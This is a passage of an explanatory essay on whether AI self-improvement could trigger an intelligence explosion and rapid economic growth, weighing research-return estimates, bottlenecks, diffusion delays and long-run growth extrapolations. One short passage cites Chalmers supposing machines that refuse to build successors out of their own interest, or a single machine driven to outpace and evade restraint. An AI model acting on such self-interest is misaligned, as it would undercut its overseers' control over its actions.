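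Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* with a shortcut. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They use an estimate that this efficiency triples each year and assume research effort does too, since the leading companies' staff and chips have both grown at about that pace. That puts *r* at 1, which is the threshold.

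Other published figures would give very different values of *r*. The paper lists estimates of yearly progress ranging from 2.5-fold, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for all the software involved. These would give an *r* of about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower *r* for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

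*r* is easily confused with another result in the same literature. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both traditional industries and AI software need ever more research effort to keep up a steady rate of progress. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research organisation Forethought are among those who found this for AI, yet they argue that a runaway is possible. Both claims can be true because a growing population of AI researchers can more than make up for ideas getting harder to find (β above zero).

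### The sceptics

Walsh expected in 2016 that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that they would improve themselves at a runaway pace. One of his arguments, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter takes this separation of speed from intelligence further. If a simulated society and its simulated surroundings all ran faster at the same rate, its members would notice no change. Human observers would see events speed up beyond their understanding, and in the end perhaps see something that looked like random noise, so a speed explosion need not look like an intelligence explosion to either group.

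This is a good reason not to call faster machines cleverer. It is a weaker objection to the prediction of sudden change, because people outside the computer would still measure that change in ordinary time. Researchers of ordinary ability who each finished a year's work in a day could still produce many results for the rest of the world, at least where they didn't have to wait for experiments. Chalmers similarly says that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

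Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it. He quotes Chalmers's claim that people would soon improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level machine, and asks why anyone should expect that. Networks had learned to recognise speech, but it was researchers who had improved the method by which networks learn, and they had found it difficult. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners in general.

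That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but part of it is out of date. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents have recently advanced the state of the art on some optimisation problems. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such a problem, though they often fail at complex debugging. Machines can therefore do some of the work of improving machines, but Walsh's argument is still a reason to ask how much of it they can take over.

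Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Advocates answer that humans are the only creatures able to design a new intelligence. Walsh replies that they are assuming what they set out to prove, because people may not be clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. Chalmers doesn't need the threshold to lie exactly at the human level, since a system well below human level could start the process if it were good at improving itself. But he does need people to be capable of building something above the threshold, wherever it lies, and Walsh is right that nobody had shown they were.

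Diminishing returns are a harder problem for the argument. Walsh cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Allen called this the complexity brake. In the model it is a large β, and the question is whether β is larger than λ. Walsh adds that even a runaway in the quality of AI systems would not guarantee runaway progress if the problems they have to solve get harder even faster. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can still speed up by the calendar when each improvement takes more work than the last, because writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and build on shared results.

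Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Hutter gives the example of a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn and no mind can do better, however fast it thinks. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no feasible computer could work it out, so players can keep improving without ever reaching it. For the real world, Hutter and a colleague defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it mathematically on a scale from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, so the measure, taken at face value, rules out infinite intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, but machines could come closer and closer to it.

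A limit on intelligence would prevent a drastic change only if humans are already near it. Hutter doubts that they are but says he cannot rule it out, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit only recently. Walsh answers that there is equally little reason to suppose that the limit lies far above human intelligence. He adds that even the fastest computer could not solve some problems, such as undecidable ones. But humans cannot solve these problems reliably either, so a machine could fail at all of them and still be far more intelligent than people.

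### Whether researchers can replace chips

Hutter directly contradicts the model on one point, finding an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if the algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this, and there is some evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to bring a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same chips can therefore do far more than before.

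But that figure doesn't show that fixed computing power is enough, because the researchers who found the savings had more chips every year to test their ideas on. AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. According to one estimate that the paper cites, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of it for final training runs in 2024. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, the researchers might have to wait a very long time to run their experiments.

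How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. If it can, a large number of AI researchers could think harder, choose better experiments and get by with fewer of them. If it can't, experiments would limit the pace of the whole process. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models that researchers are trying to improve. If they do, researchers would learn little about the largest models from small tests.

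The paper proposes a direct but expensive test, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

Revenue from AI could ease this bottleneck. If better AI earns more money, companies can buy more chips and use them to build still better AI. Progress could then accelerate even if software improvements alone could not sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to work more slowly, and they note that electric power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the supply of chips.

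### What might stop people or machines from trying

Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent an explosion than any technical obstacle. People might decide not to build the machines, or governments might stop them. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent such work, for the competitive reason Vinge had given. The machines might also be unwilling to create cleverer successors, either because their designers had made them so or because they realised it was not in their own interest.

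Chalmers thought that a single machine strongly motivated to build better ones could overcome these obstacles, but only if it came first. If it did not, other machines of similar ability might be able to restrain it. Hutter agreed that disinclination was the most likely thing to stop a singularity, but he did not think it was very likely to do so.

### Where the loop stood in September 2026

AI systems take part in AI research, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that their growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement, and that improving one component need not make a system better at research in general. Under the stricter test in *From Grind to Grasp*, a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue from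 one system to the next.

None of the most quoted figures isolates what one step in capability adds to the next. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly four times. Anthropic also said that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, find their size hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. The productivity figures are workers' own estimates, and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

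Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that quantity. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their figures, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. Without more people and chips, each doubling would then take longer than the last.

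They conclude that AI progress was not accelerating under its own power, but that the loop appeared to be getting stronger and might soon reach the threshold. They call the calculation very rough, and its result depends heavily on *r*. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already have passed it. With their lowest growth figure, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The evidence is too poor to show whether AI research has passed the threshold.

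A loop that passes the threshold can later fall back below it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they make that one free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where each test takes many. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

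In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems took over all AI research and a runaway in software followed. They guess that there is a 60 percent chance that the runaway would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgments, and they cover only software improvements, so additional chips would make progress faster. A tripling of the pace would break from the trend and be sudden for anyone working in AI, but it would still be much slower than the runaway Vinge imagined, which would take days.

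## Whether superhuman machines would change the world quickly

Even if runaway AI research produces a superintelligent machine, it won't change anyone's life until its ideas are applied outside the computer. Many texts on the singularity omit this step. Vinge addressed it by comparing natural selection with minds that test actions in advance. But testing an action mentally works only for someone who already knows how the world will respond. A machine that doesn't know how a new drug behaves in the human body has to find out, and the effects may take years to appear.

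### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that change would be rapid anyway. They think the decade starting soon after AI matches the best human researchers would more likely than not bring as much new technology as the last hundred years did, unless people agree to slow down.

They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. People walk on the Moon in 1929, and the Second World War begins and ends within about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They expect that people and institutions would not speed up along with the machines, so in a variant closer to their forecast, technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

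The forecast starts from the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4 percent a year. In its cautious scenario, AI companies can no longer scale up training by the time AI reaches the human level, and AI does not set off runaway improvements in its own software. Software still gets 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing power for running it doubles, so the research effort that AI supplies grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

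MacAskill and Moorhouse relate research effort to technology with the same equation as Cunningham and colleagues, but *A* now stands for technology as a whole. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, an estimate of how fast ideas have been getting harder to find across the economy. At these values, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, and the ten-million-fold increase would bring more than three centuries' worth. The ratio of λ to β is only about 0.3, so technology in general would keep accelerating only if the AI workforce kept multiplying.

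MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which still leaves a wide margin. They expect simulations to replace many experiments, and AI researchers to spend the equivalent of millions of years of work designing the rest. The margin looks much thinner if the tasks that researchers can do in parallel run out first, so that progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that must follow one another. In one model of this, from a footnote they credit to Phil Trammell, ten million times the effort speeds up technology only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case is then no longer clear.

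They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. This is a reasonable way to count progress, but people would still grow old and die much as they do now after a century of advances in mathematics and none in medicine.

### Machines that build machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse add a second stage, the industrial explosion, because changing the physical world takes construction as well as new ideas. Today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If robots guided by AI could do nearly all human work, factories could make the robots that build more factories, and production could double many times before a shortage of natural resources limited it.

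MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They judge today's general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. After that, growth could be fast. If factories take two years to produce other factories and devote three quarters of their output to doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of five employees on $50,000 each would pay for itself in less than six months. Fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as a sign that even faster growth is physically possible. These examples show what is physically and financially possible, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen, since factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note.

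*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion from standard models of economic growth. It defines growth as explosive when the world's yearly output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. In the usual models, investment can add machines but not workers. Once AI can replace workers, investment adds both, and most of the models predict explosive growth.

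In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, cheap digital workers are enough to produce explosive growth, without any new technology. They estimated that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, growth passes 30 percent a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, as Western countries have often done. The result is sensitive to the guess about the brain's computation, on which experts have differed enormously. If a digital worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against high confidence in that figure.

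### The gap between invention and use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI on the economy and society to take decades. They say their argument would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Each step between a new method and its effects has its own speed limit. Somebody must turn the method into a product, people must then decide to use it, and organisations must rearrange their work around it.

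Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The gains came after owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they could learn to do only by trying.

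Development takes longer where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed all human players within hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Mistakes are also dangerous in hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases after doing well in its developer's tests. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

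AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread of AI and the strict speed limits, starting with the claim that safety worries would delay adoption for decades. Even if that claim is wrong, the electrification example still holds, because factories were slow to electrify for reasons other than safety.

A better objection is that human beings had to work out the factories' new layout. Superintelligent machines might do so sooner, or start new companies that never had the old layout. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, at least as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea, and doubt that AI could be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems and would remain even if AI improved itself. This is plausible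 for laws, land and customers' habits, but less so for the know-how inside organisations, which a superior intelligence should be good at acquiring.

### The last tenth

If a product takes ten years to develop, nine for design and one for trials, machines that made the design instantaneous but left the trials unchanged would cut the total to one year. Development would be ten times faster, and greater intelligence could speed it up further only by shortening the trials. The same applies to any process in which machines eliminate 90 percent of the time.

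A tenfold speedup would still fit a century of progress into a decade, so a bottleneck of this size does not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse. A larger bottleneck would, because if trials took up a third of the original time, the process could never become more than three times faster.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

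(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. The table gives the result for three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti work through the cases of software and of cognitive work, and the last row extends their formula to 90 percent of the economy.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
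|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, about a third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.3. With that value, unlimited thinking at no cost would make the economy less than a fifth larger. If σ reaches 1, no task is essential and the gain is infinite.

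Much of the dispute depends on this number. When MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for equipment and physical work in research, they use a formula with an elasticity of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks. Past data support the economists. For instance, a study that Jones and Tonetti cite puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.4 to 0.5. But those data come from economies in which machines could do only some tasks.

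One reply to the weak-link argument is that machines may take over the last tenth too. If they removed half of the year of trials in the example, development would be twenty times faster than at the start, and if they removed all of it, there would be no limit on the speed. As other slow steps disappear, each remaining one matters more, and removing it speeds up development more.

Jones and Tonetti accept this reply in principle. They simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate of the past 70 years, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 and income reaches infinity before 2060. That happens only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If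 3 percent of tasks always require a person, growth eventually falls back to the pace at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at half a percent a year. Their examples of work that will need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and sitting up with a confused patient who has dementia.

Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and some of its data come from an unusual source: they asked ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated, and when. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers suggest, the estimated gap between how fast machines and workers improve each year falls from at least 3.6 percentage points in the machines' favor to at least 0.1. A more serious problem, if one assumes superintelligence, is that both simulations base their projections of future machines on the record of past ones. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to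 Economic Growth* (2026) objects to this and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The figure is one blogger's judgement, but the objection is sound, because a model of faster computers cannot show how an economy would respond to machines that are better than people at everything.

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may speed up the harm, since damage to one link can break a chain. Somebody who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also give little protection against such misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that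 they use slow diffusion to support their view of the labour market and rely on other arguments about misuse.

### Signs of speed and delay

The evidence so far concerns machines well short of superintelligence, so it is more useful for understanding the delays than what would overcome them. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The product had spread faster than its effects, although these figures predate the wide use of AI agents. A few occupations had already changed more, with substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

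Programming has moved much faster. Clark said at the International Monetary Fund that researchers at Anthropic now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But a tenfold increase in code does not mean ten times as many useful programs.

Mathematics shows both the speed and the delay. OpenAI's October papers left some mathematicians grieving for lost chances of human achievement and asking, as Kahn reports, whether there was any point in going on. The change came suddenly for them, long before anyone could work through the proofs. A post in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) predicted something similar, that new ideas would leave laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and suggested that growth rates would probably be a poor measure of such progress.

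Most forecasters nevertheless argue about growth rates. Asianet Newsable reports that Clark also described an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which US GDP rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is an increase of 43 percent in four years, or about 9.4 percent a year. If the larger figure includes inflation, real growth would be lower.

At 2 percent a year, the same increase would take about 18 years. So even in a scenario that Clark presents as extreme, the economy grows only four to five times faster, roughly half the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in technology. Growth of 9.4 percent a year is also far below the 30 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, which would take US GDP to about $88 trillion by 2030. But it is faster than the quicker of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, in which growth is about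 6 percent in 2030. An economy growing by 9.4 percent a year would certainly change how people live, but most people would still find life recognisable.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts only modest effects on total output, but allows that AI may bring major changes and could speed up research into diseases such as cancer. GDP can miss large changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of American farming, which employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 but became so productive that it now accounts for less than one percent of GDP. Factories run by robots could similarly transform the physical world while shrinking as a share of GDP.

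### Slowing down on purpose

People might also try to slow the change. Vinge thought competition would prevent this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument about industry. If one country waived building permits and grew as fast as it could while the others held back, it would soon have most of the world's factories. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles to explosive growth, but they think blocking growth this way would generally require lasting global cooperation, which gets harder as the cost of training AI falls.

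However, companies that rush do not always win. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, the most careful, became the leader. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was heading for closure. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. In that market, customers and regulators could see accidents and punish the company responsible. Military AI lacks this check, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis.

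The AI company researchers who appealed to governments in 2026 agree with Vinge that no company will stop alone, but they think governments could enable all the companies to slow down together. Vinge's argument is strongest against a ban by one country and weaker against an agreement that lets each side check whether the others are complying.

Governments can also delay the effects of AI without restricting its development, because they already approve drugs, license vehicles and control land use. It is hard to judge how much delay this would cause. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, even though every day counted. One reason may have been a rule requiring it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. That delay was still very short compared with the decades that Narayanan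 and Kapoor expect.

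## The argument from the long-run record of growth

Some writers predict an abrupt break by extrapolating from history. They take estimates of the world's population or output over thousands of years, find that growth has sped up, and project that acceleration into this century. AI enters the argument late, if at all, as the most likely cause of further acceleration. Because the argument needs no theory of what intelligent machines could do, it avoids the disputes about research returns and weak links. But it depends heavily on the accuracy of the old estimates and on whether history has a pattern that will continue.

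### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who all worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, made the best-known early forecast of this kind. In *Doomsday*, they calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The forecast was partly a joke; UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the university's alumni association, notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

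The reasoning was more serious. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food and space, because each extra fly makes life harder for the rest. Humans can talk, so they can form coalitions, and von Foerster and colleagues suggested that a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. Each extra person might then make life easier for the others. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

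*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left until doomsday halves. The typical error was about 7 percent, and the doomsday date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

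| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the article and doomsday, the population was still ahead of the formula. In early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives well over a trillion people, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

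The formula failed because it needed population growth to keep accelerating. Growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half, according to a post by David Roodman on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports that women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. He cites one explanation, that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. The 24 population estimates showed no sign of the coming decline in fertility.

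Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to bring the average family down to just over two children, and they listed heavy taxes on larger families as one method. The average family has since shrunk to nearly that size.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's three periods of steady growth suggest jumps rather than a smooth curve. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he puts the doubling times at about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60).

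The figure of "a week to a month" in Hanson's article doesn't follow from the article's own numbers, though it would roughly follow from the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years in his earlier work.

The transition itself would also be quick. The shift to farming and the industrial revolution each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, and the industrial revolution took a few centuries. If the next transition were as gradual relative to the previous doubling time, Hanson calculates, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. He bases these figures only on the past jumps in growth. He thinks only something that relieves the shortage of human time and attention could cause such a change, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and he suggests machine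 intelligence.

Two jumps are a tiny sample. Even if a third jump is certain and its size comes from the same distribution as the first two, there is only a one-in-three chance that its size falls between theirs, as the range of three weeks to three months requires. It is also unclear how many jumps to count. Hanson's first attempt, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years. In a longer paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000), he compared two ways of fitting the record. One splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps and gives forecasts from 18 days to four years. The other, which he preferred, has a single, drawn-out industrial transition and gives forecasts from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his last revision of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson claims only that the record "weakly suggests"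 a doubling time measured in days.

The timing of the next jump is even less certain. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the preferred version puts the jump in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets a date of 2072 by instead comparing the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years. Other ways of counting give dates as late as 2162.

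Hanson tested his method on the past. Given only data up to 1900, the version with two smaller jumps predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. It actually grew 37-fold, while the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold. The first result is impressive, but the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, and predicting how a jump will continue is easier than predicting one that hasn't started.

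Later figures count against the preferred version, in which the industrial mode catches up with the farming mode in 2020. The economy's growth rate should then have been halfway between the rates of the two modes, with output doubling about every twelve and a half years. Roodman's figures show that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's argument covers much more than economics. The American historian Henry Adams anticipated it when he took the doubling of coal extraction as a sign of a general law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

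Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that because new technologies build on old ones, each S-curve is steeper than the last and the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. In his account, the process runs from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to the merger of human and machine intelligence. Fisher and Severini note that he treats this as the destiny of the universe. Bostrom thinks only that present trends are likely to continue.

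Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones such as the origin of life, the first stone tools, farming and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that the choice of milestones was arbitrary. A line like this can appear even without any acceleration. If someone lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, which makes a perfectly straight line. The events most people know are spaced roughly this way, because people know the recent past in far more detail than the remote past.

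Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists made by other people, and their events fell along much the same line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory. It is a weaker answer to the objection that people remember recent events better, because the people who made the lists were also looking back from modern times. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of the lists, rejected Kurzweil's conclusion and argued that change itself follows an S-curve and will slow down. Kurzweil can answer that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. That has often happened with computing hardware, but it isn't guaranteed to happen again.

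Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, objected that the chart counts time backwards from the present, so the line always leads to the present. If someone had drawn it in 1900, it would have seemed to show a singularity arriving at about that time.

Kelly's objection applies, at least in part, to any graph that counts years back from a chosen date. Hanson's main graph counts back from 2050, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary", but he also drew one that avoids the problem by comparing the growth rate with the size of the economy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes a similar comparison using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, and finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy. This form of the argument is better because the pattern doesn't depend on when somebody draws the graph.

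### Growth that rises with size

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this pattern. He argued that more people produce more ideas, and that everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. In a poor society, better techniques mostly increase the number of people who can be fed, and those people then produce more ideas. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that until about 1960 the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population, much as von Foerster and colleagues had assumed.

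Roodman applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks, so that an epidemic or an early invention could change the course of history. Roughly,

growth rate = *s* · *y*^*B* + δ + random shocks

where *y* is world output, *s* and δ are constants, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. It corresponds to φ − 1 in Sandberg's equation, so growth is hyperbolic if *B* is above zero. Roodman's estimate of *B* is 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises the first term by almost half.

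In the median simulation from 2019 onwards, output becomes infinite in 2047. The 95 percent range is 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman does not believe in infinite output. The fitted line also gives a forecast that people can check fairly soon, with world output rising from about $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. That requires average growth of about 11 percent a year, three times the average between 2000 and 2019.

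Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Compared with the simulations, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, and those since 1990 are all unusually low. So the model predicts poorly for both the industrial revolution and recent decades, the periods with the best data.

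The result also depends heavily on which quantity the model describes. When Roodman used population instead of output, the median explosion date moved from 2047 to 2175. When he used output per person, the fit was so poor that the median simulated history had already exploded by 6600 BC.

Roodman also challenges the forecast, held by most economists, that growth will stay steady or slow down. Standard models produce steady growth only because the modellers assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Roodman asks what happens if output is also invested in improving technology. In his example, a society starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can invest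 four times as much, which triples every input and raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth of this kind speeds up by itself, and Roodman finds that in such models it almost never settles at a constant rate.

The economy may also collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, output rose steeply and then fell to almost nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The reasoning used to predict a sudden rise from the long-run record therefore also allows a sudden fall.

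### How good the ancient figures are

Roodman's record begins in 10,000 BC with a world output of $1.6 billion. This is an estimate, made by multiplying an estimated four million people by $400 each, a figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of output before then mostly reflect estimates of population.

Historians have little evidence for the early dates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas is one of the most widely used sources, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer and DeLong both relied on the atlas for dates back to 10,000 BC, and Hanson took most of his figures from DeLong, so their results confirm one another less than they seem to.

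Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological evidence that economists had apparently not used before, and judged that the best of it, if anything, counted slightly against steady acceleration. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off step fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Kremer's explanation may also overstate how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

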